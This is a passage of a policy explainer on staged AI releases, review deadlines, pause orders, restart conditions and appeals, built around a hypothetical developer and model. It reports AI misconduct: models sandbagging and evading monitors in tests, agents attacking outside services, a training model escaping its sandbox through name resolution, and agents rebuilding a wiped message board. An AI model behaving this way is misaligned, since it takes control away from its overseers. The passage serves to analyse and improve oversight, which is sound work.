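A gap of a few days between releasing a model to the first organisations and releasing it to all paying users is short by the standards of Marlow's plan. OpenAI could notice a common failure in that time, but it would learn little about attackers who had only just received the model.

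### Why nobody can reverse the publication of weights

Most of Astra's safeguards run on OpenAI's computers. Classifiers check requests and answers, staff review suspicious accounts, and a monitor can stop a task midway. If OpenAI published the weights, anyone who downloaded them could run Astra without these safeguards. The copies would keep the refusals trained into the model, but people with modest resources can often remove those with a little more training. When researchers found a new jailbreak, OpenAI could not fix the copies, and neither the company nor a court could find them all.

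Reviewers should therefore test the most dangerous model that someone could make from the weights. For Heron 2, that means removing the refusals, training it further on hacking and giving it the best available tools. They also have to allow for better tools in later years. A clean record from stage 4 is weak evidence because the safeguards were in place then. Marlow could wait until other public models are equally capable or defenders have repaired the flaws that Heron 2 can find, but it could not publish the weights as a trial.

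### What a clean stage proves

Suppose the test teams in stage 1 complete 3,000 sessions without a serious event. If the true rate of such events is p per session, the chance of a record this clean is

(1 − p)^3,000

That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 in 1,000, so reviewers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than that. The 3 in the earlier rule of thumb, 3 ÷ n, comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

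Marlow applies the seemingly low rate of 1 in 1,000 to public use. If Heron 2 has 10 million sessions a day, the evidence is compatible with up to 10,000 serious events daily.

| Clean sessions | Rate probably below | Events a day still possible at 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

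At the pace of stage 2, the 40 firms would need nearly eight years to reach the last row, while the public would need three days. So Marlow cannot prove such a low rate before the model is widely available, and has to gather the missing evidence by monitoring the model after release.

The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower or even zero. If the monitor catches only half of serious events, 3,000 sessions with none detected give a bound of 1 in 500. If it catches all of them, one observed event raises the bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of sessions, or 1 in 630 for 3,000 sessions. After a repair, Marlow may start a new count, but it cannot drop the event from the old count and keep the other 2,999 sessions as evidence.

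Counting sessions works for harms that a company can survive and learn from. If an event could kill thousands of people, even one a decade is too many, and no feasible trial could show that the rate is lower than that. For those harms, reviewers need evidence that the model lacks the capability or that the public cannot access it.

### Trusted testers and later users

The calculation also assumes that later sessions resemble the ones already counted. Companies choose early testers for their trustworthiness, so they are the people least likely to misuse the model. They know that the company is watching, mostly use the model for business, and have an account manager to call when something looks odd. Later users will include criminals, children and people who leave an agent unattended with full control of a computer.

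OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a trial of this kind, meant to test whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still complete normal work. The US government had approved each of the roughly 20 partners by name, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). Such a group can report well on ordinary work, but its sessions contain hardly any real attempts at misuse.

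In stage 3, Marlow deals with part of this problem by choosing customers at random. Their habits match those of the whole customer base, but a small sample may still miss the rare dangerous user. If one account in 100,000 belongs to a serious attacker, a random sample of 10,000 accounts has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Paid teams therefore have to play the attackers, and reviewers should report the teams' results separately. If Marlow added the teams' 500 attacks to 300,000 ordinary sessions, a safeguard that failed against every attack would still have an overall failure rate of under 0.2 per cent.

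### Tests that a model may recognise

A test can mislead even if it covers the right people and tasks, because a model may behave differently when it recognises the test. Suppose Heron 2 recognises 80 per cent of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 1 per cent of all other sessions. The tests would show a rate of 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the rate in real use. Reviewers can set aside runs in which Heron 2 writes "this looks like a test" in its working notes, but not runs in which it recognises the test without writing that down.

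Models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable for this purpose. The newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could control its reasoning when instructed to in 1.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its reasoning even better and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it did so undetected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

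These results show what Astra can do when asked to hide, not whether it hides on its own. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra concealed messages inside innocent-looking text. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra as by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, the two findings are hard to combine, because fewer flags may mean that there is less misbehaviour or that the monitors now miss more of it. Monitors also examine a model's actions, so poorer visibility probably does not explain the whole difference. A reviewer could learn more by planting known misbehaviour in both models' records and comparing how much the monitor catches in each.

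OpenAI's "honeypot" test has a similar weakness. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of runs that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect limits, which was a focus of its training, or it may have recognised a trap based on a well-known incident. By late September the UK AI Security Institute had tested Astra in another setting. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks through software suppliers. Reviewers relying on the honeypot alone would have missed this, so they should require at least one test that the developer did not design.

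### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October and to build it into ChatGPT and Codex. On 28 September it announced that it would not, because its internal tests had shown the decline in honesty and restraint described earlier. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

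Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. With a single average score, this improvement could have hidden the decline. Marlow would avoid that by setting a separate minimum for each kind of behaviour and refusing any version that falls below one of them.

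The refusal covered only the release. OpenAI hoped to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and develop later models from it, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blog thezvi. OpenAI had said that GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it was withholding, was separate from the models whose training it had paused. But in WBOI's radio interview *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, the host said that OpenAI had paused the withheld model's training too. A reviewer who refuses a release should therefore state whether staff may keep using the model and whether training may continue.

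OpenAI gave up something by waiting. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a clear edge at the time, according to thezvi. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. A company with an ageing product would find it much harder to wait.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government became involved in this process in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gives several departments 60 days to create a secret method for testing models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for seeing the strongest models early.

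The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Developers may ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. Under the order, the government's period comes before the first trusted partners get access, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' stage and does not provide for a verdict at the end of the 30 days.

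The order also states that this section does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one anyway without statutory authority.

An earlier draft had a 90-day review, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the cut to 30 calendar days because developers could fit the review alongside their other work before a release. He also wrote that the framework was meant only for a marked advance in hacking ability and would not cover "incremental version numbers". However, companies choose their own version numbers, so a reviewer can learn little about a model from them.

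The administration finished the framework in early August but kept it private. The order does not classify the framework, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some details from people who had heard about the contents. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. The framework excludes open models, and so leaves out the only stage of release that nobody can reverse. It also does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

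Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This lets officials test nearly the same system that the public receives, but it leaves developers little time to fix any faults. If companies also submitted an earlier version, officials could find faults while there is still time to fix them, then check the repairs in the later version.

On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that this was still true on 13 October and listed unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments. Neither of OpenAI's September posts on Astra's safety mentioned a federal review.

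### The GPT-5.6 preview

The government was already influencing releases before it had finished the framework. On 26 June OpenAI began a limited preview of the GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a procedure in which OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. The preview lasted 13 days, until the administration approved a broad release and OpenAI opened the models to the public on 9 July (Quartz, 2026).

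In tests on two browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws and some parts of a working attack but did not assemble a complete one. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the Critical level. However, it said that benchmarks cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for releasing in phases. OpenAI still objected to making government-controlled access a lasting default, saying that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders.

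OpenAI called its participation voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) disagrees, because two weeks earlier the government had used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. No law made OpenAI wait, but it had just seen what could happen to a company in dispute with the administration. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, complained of an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. A company under such a regime cannot tell what evidence would satisfy officials, so it has more reason to build relationships with them than to improve its safeguards.

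### When the review clock runs out

De Mooy observes that the GPT-5.6 episode left undefined when the review period began, what could extend it, and what would happen when it ended. The last matters most, because a busy reviewer will often reach the deadline without a decision. The model can then be either released by default or held by default.

De Mooy wants the government's review to end in release unless officials invoke a specific legal power and state their reasons. Companies' own rules, by contrast, usually block release by default. For example, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, however long that takes.

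| | Release by default | Hold by default |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Has to finish on time, but may refuse in haste on the last day | Can leave a hard case undecided at no cost to itself |
| Developer | Gains by filing late or burying the reviewer in paper | Gains by filing early and completely, or by courting officials |
| When files pile up | Dangerous models may go out unread | Safe models wait |

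Suppose an agency can examine three models a month and receives five. If models are released by default, two a month go out unexamined. If they are held by default, 12 are waiting after half a year, which is four months of work for the agency. Neither rule makes up for the shortage of staff, but the choice between them determines whether the public or developers bear its effects.

American drug regulation has different rules for testing and selling a drug. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it submits its plan, unless the Food and Drug Administration orders a hold. It may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. Doctors can stop a trial, which involves few people compared with the millions a drug can reach on general sale.

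The same division suits AI models. If an outside reviewer has not answered by the deadline, Marlow could admit its 40 firms, because it can close their accounts. Marlow should wait for the reviewer's decision before opening Heron 2 to everyone or publishing its weights. Under either rule, the review period should start only when the developer has filed everything on a published list, and should pause while the developer owes an answer. Otherwise a developer could use up the time by withholding a document.

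Executive Order 14409 contains neither rule. The framework is voluntary, so a developer may legally release a model at any time. In practice, OpenAI waited until the administration approved GPT-5.6, which amounts to holding a release by default with no deadline for the government to decide.

### A decision form

De Mooy proposes that every government review end in one of five outcomes, each with written reasons tied to published standards. No other outcome is allowed, so an official can't end a review by vaguely asking the developer to wait. The form below lists her five outcomes, with suggested entries for Heron 2.

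| Outcome | What the reviewer must add | Example for Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The version, group and functions approved | Open stage 3 as planned |
| Proceed with conditions | Each condition and who will check it | Open stage 3 if staff answer urgent alerts within 30 minutes |
| Limited deployment | Who may have access, why, and what would widen it | Give hacking functions to 40 verified defenders |
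| Bounded delay for more evidence | The missing evidence and an end date | Wait 14 days for a second test of the monitor |
| Restriction under a legal power | The statute and the facts that satisfy it | Suspend supply under the section named |

The form should also record the date the clock started, the evidence the reviewer read and any dissent. A substantial update needs a new form. A developer who is refused approval can contest the specific written reasons.

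By this standard, the public information about the GPT-5.6 preview lacked most of what a limited deployment should specify. The public learned that the government had approved about 20 partners, but not how it chose them or what finding would have kept the model restricted. OpenAI published much more about Astra, including test results, the restricted functions and the group that would get them next. However, it did not give a date for that next step or say what evidence would permit it.

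The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits none of the five outcomes. De Mooy wrote the list for a government, which needs a legal power to refuse. A company can reject a version simply because it is not good enough, so Marlow should add a sixth outcome, "reject this version", recording which test the version failed and the minimum it had to reach.

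## Ordering a pause, limiting it and lifting it

Any approval can turn out to be mistaken, and then somebody has to stop work already under way. OpenAI had trouble doing this on 20 September 2026, when a model in training reached the internet from a sandbox meant to keep it offline. Zinner (2026) describes the incident in *What Would It Take to Restart?*, a newsletter article based on OpenAI's incident report. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

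### Four kinds of stop

People use the word "pause" for stops that differ in who orders them and how much they cover.

| Kind | Who orders it | What stops | What usually ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt of one workload | Software applying a rule written earlier | One run or session | A duty officer finds a false alarm, or engineers repair the fault |
| Company-wide pause | The company's own officers | A class of work, such as all RL on the strongest models | The same officers decide that the safeguards are good enough |
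| Government order | An official acting under a statute | Usually supply to customers | The official or a court lifts it |
| Coordinated pause | Several companies, an auditor they share, or a law | Similar work at every participating company | The companies reach agreed safety thresholds |

Because "pause" is a vague word, compatible statements can look contradictory. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own in-house tests, and shut off higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Both statements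 could be true, because the first was about whole models and the second about particular kinds of work.

### What a pause order states

A sound order has eight entries:

1. The activity stopped, described exactly enough for an engineer to tell whether her own job is covered.
2. What may continue.
3. The trigger, meaning the event or rule that led to the order.
4. The evidence, including what nobody knows yet.
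5. The person who gave the order and the source of their authority.
6. The time at which it expires.
7. The person or body that may extend it.
8. The lifting conditions.

If an agent in one of Heron 2's RL runs got a reply from an outside website, Marlow's duty security officer could issue the following order within the hour.

> **Pause order 4, 3 March, 10:20.** At 09:35 an agent in run 212 received a reply from an outside website. The evidence is the network logs and the agent's transcript, which have been copied to storage that the research team cannot alter. We do not know whether other runs used the same route. Under the standing stop rule, R. Osei, duty security officer, orders a stop to every RL run, evaluation and internal task in which Heron 2 can execute code or use tools. Pretraining without tools, customers' use of Heron, and tests needed to find the fault may continue, but the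 tests must run on an isolated cluster and the security team must log each one. This order expires on 6 March at 10:20. The outside review panel may extend it by up to 14 days at a time, with written reasons. The conditions for lifting the pause are that (a) engineers have reproduced the escape and closed the route; (b) a team that did not make the repair has tried for five days to get out and failed; (c) the automatic stop has worked in 100 of 100 staged escapes; and (d) the panel agrees in writing that Marlow has met the first three conditions.

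The second entry, the exemption for safety work, is easy to neglect. Engineers often cannot find a fault without running the model that exposed it, so an order that stops all work also stops the investigation. The exemption needs limits because safety work is hard to tell from capability work, so the example requires isolation and logging.

The officer's order lasts three days, but the conditions for lifting it will take longer to meet, so she has to bring in the panel almost at once. If the panel misses the deadline, the order expires with the fault still there. Marlow can keep the run from restarting at that point by treating the order and the approval separately. The original approval relied on a claim in the safety case that the model could not reach the internet. Because that claim was false, the approval no longer holds, and the run needs a new one even after the order expires.

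### Longer stops need stronger evidence

The inequality used earlier for delays also shows how sure someone should be before ordering a stop. A stop is worth its cost if

chance that it prevents the loss > c × t ÷ H

with c, t and H as before. At Marlow's $2 million a day, the results are as follows.

| Length of stop | Cost | Chance needed for a $1bn loss | Chance needed for a $200bn loss |
|---|---|---|---|
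| 3 days | $6m | 0.6% | 0.003% |
| 14 days | $28m | 2.8% | 0.014% |
| 90 days | $180m | 18% | 0.09% |

An officer who only partly understands an alert might estimate a 1 per cent chance that a pause would prevent a $1 billion loss. That chance justifies a three-day pause but not a two-week one. So it makes sense to let one junior person order a short pause on weak evidence, and to ask for better evidence from whoever extends it. For the worst harms, even a tiny chance of preventing them justifies a long pause, and the argument for a short time limit depends more on preventing abuse than on cost.

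### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune, four unnamed services. It paused again after the September escape. The table compares the two pauses.

| | After the Hugging Face attack | After the September escape |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | RL training on the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run, until 28 August | Training, evaluation and inference involving tools, for the most capable models |
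| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Attacks by teams of AI agents on OpenAI's own containment |
| Condition for resuming | New safety and security requirements in place | Confidence in "additional safeguards" |
| Resumed | In steps, with some small experimental runs still on hold on 1 September | 1 October |
| Who decided to resume | OpenAI; its posts name no person or committee | OpenAI; news reports attribute the decision to the company as a whole |

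The first case involved several stops of different lengths. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from producing output in runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code. On 7 August, when it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking capabilities, it also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced the two-week pause in RL training without giving its dates. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News says the pause came in July.

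OpenAI exempted smaller runs so that it could observe how the models behaved and test its safeguards before it resumed full-scale training. It also gave safety and alignment work first access to the newly secured systems. Both choices help a company collect the evidence it needs to end a pause. However, smaller runs still change a model's weights, so a pause that exempts them slows training without stopping it.

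OpenAI restarted the largest run after putting its new requirements in place. It has described many of them, including stronger isolation and wider monitoring, but it did not publish the results the run had to achieve, so outsiders can't tell how well the new measures worked.

The September pause covered more kinds of work. In Zinner's description, "involving tool use" applies to both training and inference, so pretraining, which involves no tools, would fall outside the pause. The Associated Press described it simply as a pause in training the latest models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that RL training and internal inference resumed, which suggests that customers kept access to released models throughout.

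The length of OpenAI's pause is uncertain. The Tribune's headline figure of 11 days counts from 20 September, but the Associated Press dates the decision to pause to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal government websites. OpenAI may have stopped the affected run first and widened the pause later, in which case the wider pause lasted about six days.

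OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Outsiders cannot check whether a company is confident. According to Zinner, the incident report was more specific. OpenAI would verify that it had closed the route, run more attacks on its own defences, and start a fresh run instead of continuing to train the model that had escaped.

Those attacks produced the main evidence for the restart. The Tribune reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and that the company fixed the weaknesses they used. Afterwards, OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording leaves open whether a determined agent could find a harder route.

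OpenAI published this evidence in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, 22 days after it had resumed training, so outsiders who found the evidence weak could not have objected before the restart. The day before publication, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported several new vulnerabilities from a separate review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the patches. The review shows that outsiders can find serious faults in the systems OpenAI relies on, though it does not show that the October restart was unsafe.

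Although the pause has ended, OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe those safeguards.

### Writing conditions that someone can check

A company can derive conditions for lifting a pause from the safety case that failed. According to Zinner, OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The public summary did not mention what would happen after detection. The table adds an assumption about that and suggests a condition for each of the three.

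| Assumption | What happened | Lifting condition |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | It found a route through the service that turns domain names into network addresses | Two independent barriers block the route, and a separate team fails to find another in a fixed number of days |
| The monitor notices successful attempts | It caught this run, but misjudged some other requests because the replies were useless | The monitor flags a fixed share of planted connections, including ones that return nothing useful |
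| Someone stops the run promptly | The automatic stop failed | The stop works in 100 of 100 staged escapes |

By the rule of thumb given earlier, 100 successes in 100 trials are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. The staged escapes must also happen in the same environments as the real work. OpenAI had a detector for the kind of unusual traffic the model used, but had configured it to exclude the environment where this run took place.

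Marlow should write its conditions for restarting before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise, people who want to restart can choose conditions that the repaired system happens to meet. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run also lacked a published test for ending it.

Closing the route that a model used may not prevent a recurrence. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a report by a UN scientific panel, describe an example from OpenAI's earlier incident. OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had used to exchange messages and wiped their message board, but within days of the evaluations restarting, the agents had built a new board. The September escape happened even though OpenAI's scoring system already penalised it. The conditions for lifting a pause may therefore have to cover the model's behaviour as well as its containment, and the order should allow for the run never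 resuming.

The first days after a restart also deserve caution. Marlow could restart on a twentieth of its machines for two days, with staff watching, and expand only if nothing unexplained happens. A mistake would then affect fewer runs, and real work would provide better evidence than the tests could.

### When a government gives the order

In June 2026 the American government used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models out of service for about 18 or 19 days. Export controls are an awkward way to pause a model. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends specified technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States. The law exists to protect national security and serve foreign policy, so an official deciding on a licence mainly considers who will receive the technology and what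 they might do with it. The official could therefore refuse a licence even if the model behaved well. The rules also would not stop an American company from training a model that behaves badly, provided it did so in the United States with American staff.

Such an order can also affect more people than it legally covers. A company that cannot establish every user's nationality may have to close a model to everyone. Businesses that have built services on the model then lose it immediately, including domestic customers the controls were never meant to affect. To restore access, the company has to obtain a licence or persuade officials to withdraw the requirement, and neither necessarily involves a technical test that engineers could work towards. An order that followed the eight-entry form would at least specify which users must lose access and what would restore it.

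European law has a power written for models. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission, where necessary and appropriate, to request that the provider of a general-purpose model do any of three things:

- comply with certain duties under the act, such as keeping technical documentation
- reduce a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the Union
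- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

Before making a request under Article 93, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make binding any commitments the provider offers there to reduce a systemic risk. A provider that does not comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 began to apply only on 2 August 2026, so by the end of November the Commission had been able to use it for less than four months.

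All the measures in the third group concern supply. The act exempts development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would struggle to use Article 93 against a run like OpenAI's in September. That model was still in training, and it escaped within the developer's own systems. The Commission may nevertheless know about such a run. A provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the act's computing threshold of 10^25 operations, and the provider can learn this before training ends.

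The Commission still has indirect influence over training. A company that expects the Commission to restrict its next model has less reason to finish training it, and the Commission could ask for changes to a model already on sale that require further training. Neither would help within the hours or days in which an escaped agent can do damage.

### A pause that several companies join

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way to make a pause spread, so that a careful company would not fall behind its rivals. Their scheme has five steps:

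1. Developers, or outside testers, check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and take the same measures for their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
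5. Developers resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

Unlike a general moratorium, this scheme has a trigger, so most development continues until a model fails. But Alaga and Schuett leave open where the threshold for failure should lie and what makes two models "similar". Companies would disagree most on these points. A developer ordered to stop because of someone else's result would have a strong reason to argue that its own model is different.

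The scheme also changes what a company gains from testing. If Marlow's model fails, its rivals have to stop too, so Marlow falls less far behind them by reporting the failure. But the rivals have to stop because of a test they did not run, so they may press everyone to test less severely.

The scheme as described responds only to a model's capabilities, so it would also miss some reasons for pausing. OpenAI, for example, paused in September because of how a model behaved. Alaga and Schuett write that developers could in principle add alignment tests, but they leave that extension for later work.

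Competition law is another obstacle. An agreement among rivals to temporarily withhold a product resembles the agreements to limit output that American and European law prohibit. Safety is not a reliable defence in the United States. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could argue that a narrow pause tied to a failed test is very different from a ban on price bidding, but they would be taking a legal risk.

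Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The exposure in the table is a general assessment, and the facts of a real arrangement could change it.

| Version | Why other developers pause | Exposure to competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low if each company decides alone, higher if they discuss it privately |
| Collective agreement | They have promised each other | High |
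| Shared auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, since a court could treat the contracts as one agreement among rivals |
| Legal duty | A statute requires it | Low |

Alaga and Schuett suggest that notifying companies through a third party could avoid some of the competition concerns. An auditor could tell Marlow that a rival's model had failed a hacking test without revealing the rival's schedule or methods. The companies would then share less commercial information, but they would still have agreed with each other to stop work. A statute is the legally safest route, but it would probably take the longest to obtain.

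### Stop rules for an outside supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues would put the power to stop in the hands of someone outside the company's chain of command. Their October 2026 paper proposes an independent team in each frontier laboratory, with an employee's access and the authority to halt a few listed actions. The main rules are:

- The list is short and public. It covers starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated capability level, and letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox.
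- One person holds the stop authority. That person does not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory cannot dismiss them.
- A concern goes first to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.
- The laboratory publishes who holds each power, who can override it and which body must hear of the override.
- An emergency stop lasts only a short time, and only the independent body can extend it.

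Contracts would set these rules at first, and legislation would later make them permanent. The contracts would also have to specify what evidence a stop requires and which body the supervisor answers to.

The emergency rule divides the power to pause between the supervisor and an independent body. The supervisor sees the danger first and can stop work at once, but cannot block a company's work indefinitely because the stop soon ends. The independent body has time to hear both sides and has no earlier decision of its own to defend. The rule works only if the body can meet before the stop ends. If the stop lasts three days and the body takes a week to assemble, every emergency stop will lapse without review.

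The three listed actions do not expressly include resuming a paused run. A company could argue that the supervisor's authority covers only new runs and that it is continuing an old one. A contract should therefore treat resuming a paused run as starting a new one.

A regulator may also hold a power and never use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, which voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They therefore want every laboratory to show that its stop has been used or tested under independent observation, or else admit that it hasn't. Marlow could test its own by having the supervisor halt a harmless run without warning and timing how long it takes to stop. OpenAI might have discovered the fault in its automatic stop this way before September.

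### Who should decide to restart

The company that lost control of a model usually knows most about what happened. Its engineers built the systems, can read all the logs and know which repairs are practical. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, takes a similar view in an interview that Zinner discusses. He says a company should find the cause, fix it and improve its process, and he calls the problem "as simple as engineering". An outsider would need weeks to learn what the engineers already know, and the delay has drawbacks.

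But the engineers also trusted the safeguards before those safeguards failed, and OpenAI's engineers had missed the significance of the traffic they saw in May. A company that decides alone whether to restart is judging the repair of its own mistake, and it loses money every day until it approves that repair. The journalist Ezra Klein argues that laboratories should have to show that self-improving AI is safe before they pursue it. The same requirement could apply to a restart, but it would mean little if the laboratory judged whether it had met it.

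The argument from knowledge supports having the company investigate the failure, design the repair and write the case for restarting, but gives much less support to letting it decide alone. A second decision-maker can help even if it knows less. Suppose Marlow would approve one in five unsound restarts, and an outside panel with poorer information would approve one in three. If both have to agree and their mistakes are unrelated, only one unsound restart in 15 goes ahead. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because the panel relies partly on Marlow's evidence and so will make some of the same mistakes. The panel will also hold up some safe restarts. If Marlow wrongly holds up 5 per cent of those and the panel independently holds up 15 per cent, together they hold up 19 per cent.

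That cost is too high to accept every time a session is stopped. When one workload is halted automatically, a duty officer from outside the team can allow it to restart. After a model has escaped its container, an outside check before restarting is worth the delay, even though a five-day check would cost Marlow $10 million.

Huang welcomes outside auditors, so the practical disagreement is over when they see the evidence and what they can do about it. OpenAI could have shown its September test results to an outside evaluator before 1 October and published the evaluator's opinion on the day it resumed. OpenAI would have had good reason to publish the details later, because one of the flaws it found was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many web servers use. Attackers could have used a public description to exploit the flaw before those servers were patched. An evaluator working inside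 the company could read about such a flaw at once, without waiting for the patch.

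## Appealing an approval, a refusal or a pause order

Reviewers can make mistakes. Suppose an American agency orders Marlow to withdraw Heron 2 from all customers for 19 days because government testers used it to break into a simulated hospital network. Marlow believes the testers had an early copy without the safeguards that customers get. An appeal would let Marlow make that argument to someone who did not make the decision.

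### The steps of an appeal

Before Marlow can appeal, it needs to know the reasons for the decision. A notice that lists only "unacceptable cyber risk" gives Marlow's engineers nothing to check, but if the notice identifies the copy tested, they can find the mistake in an hour. De Mooy wants developers to receive the evidence, the reasoning and the standard applied, with only narrow redactions for national security. The notice should also explain how to get the restriction lifted and allow an appeal to another authority.

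The rules then have to specify who may appeal. Marlow may appeal because the order names it. Its customers lose the service, but many appeal systems would bar them from appealing because the order is not addressed to them.

Next comes the question of whether the decision stands during the appeal. One answer will not suit every decision, since some mistakes are easier to undo than others. A sensible set of defaults would be:

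| Decision under appeal | During the appeal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to open the next stage | The refusal stands | The stage can still open later |
| Pause order | The order stands until it expires or the appeal body suspends it | The danger may be real |
| Approval of access that the company can withdraw | Access begins, but the appeal body may suspend it | The company can close the accounts |
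| Approval to publish weights | Publication waits for the result | A successful appeal could not recall the copies |

Existing systems differ on whether an appeal suspends the decision. An appeal to the European Chemicals Agency's board of appeal suspends the agency's decision, which is often a demand for test data, but an appeal against a decision of the EU's aviation safety agency does not. Delaying a chemical test does less immediate harm than letting an unsafe aircraft keep flying.

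The outcome of an appeal can depend on what evidence the appeal body may examine. A court usually reads the file the agency had and asks whether it supports the decision. A technical body could load the current Heron 2 and repeat the test. If the testers had the wrong copy and nothing in the file showed it, the court might uphold an order that the technical body would cancel.

The body hearing the appeal may cancel the decision, send it back for the agency to reconsider, or replace it with its own. Courts usually do not replace a technical decision.

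### People who want to contest an approval

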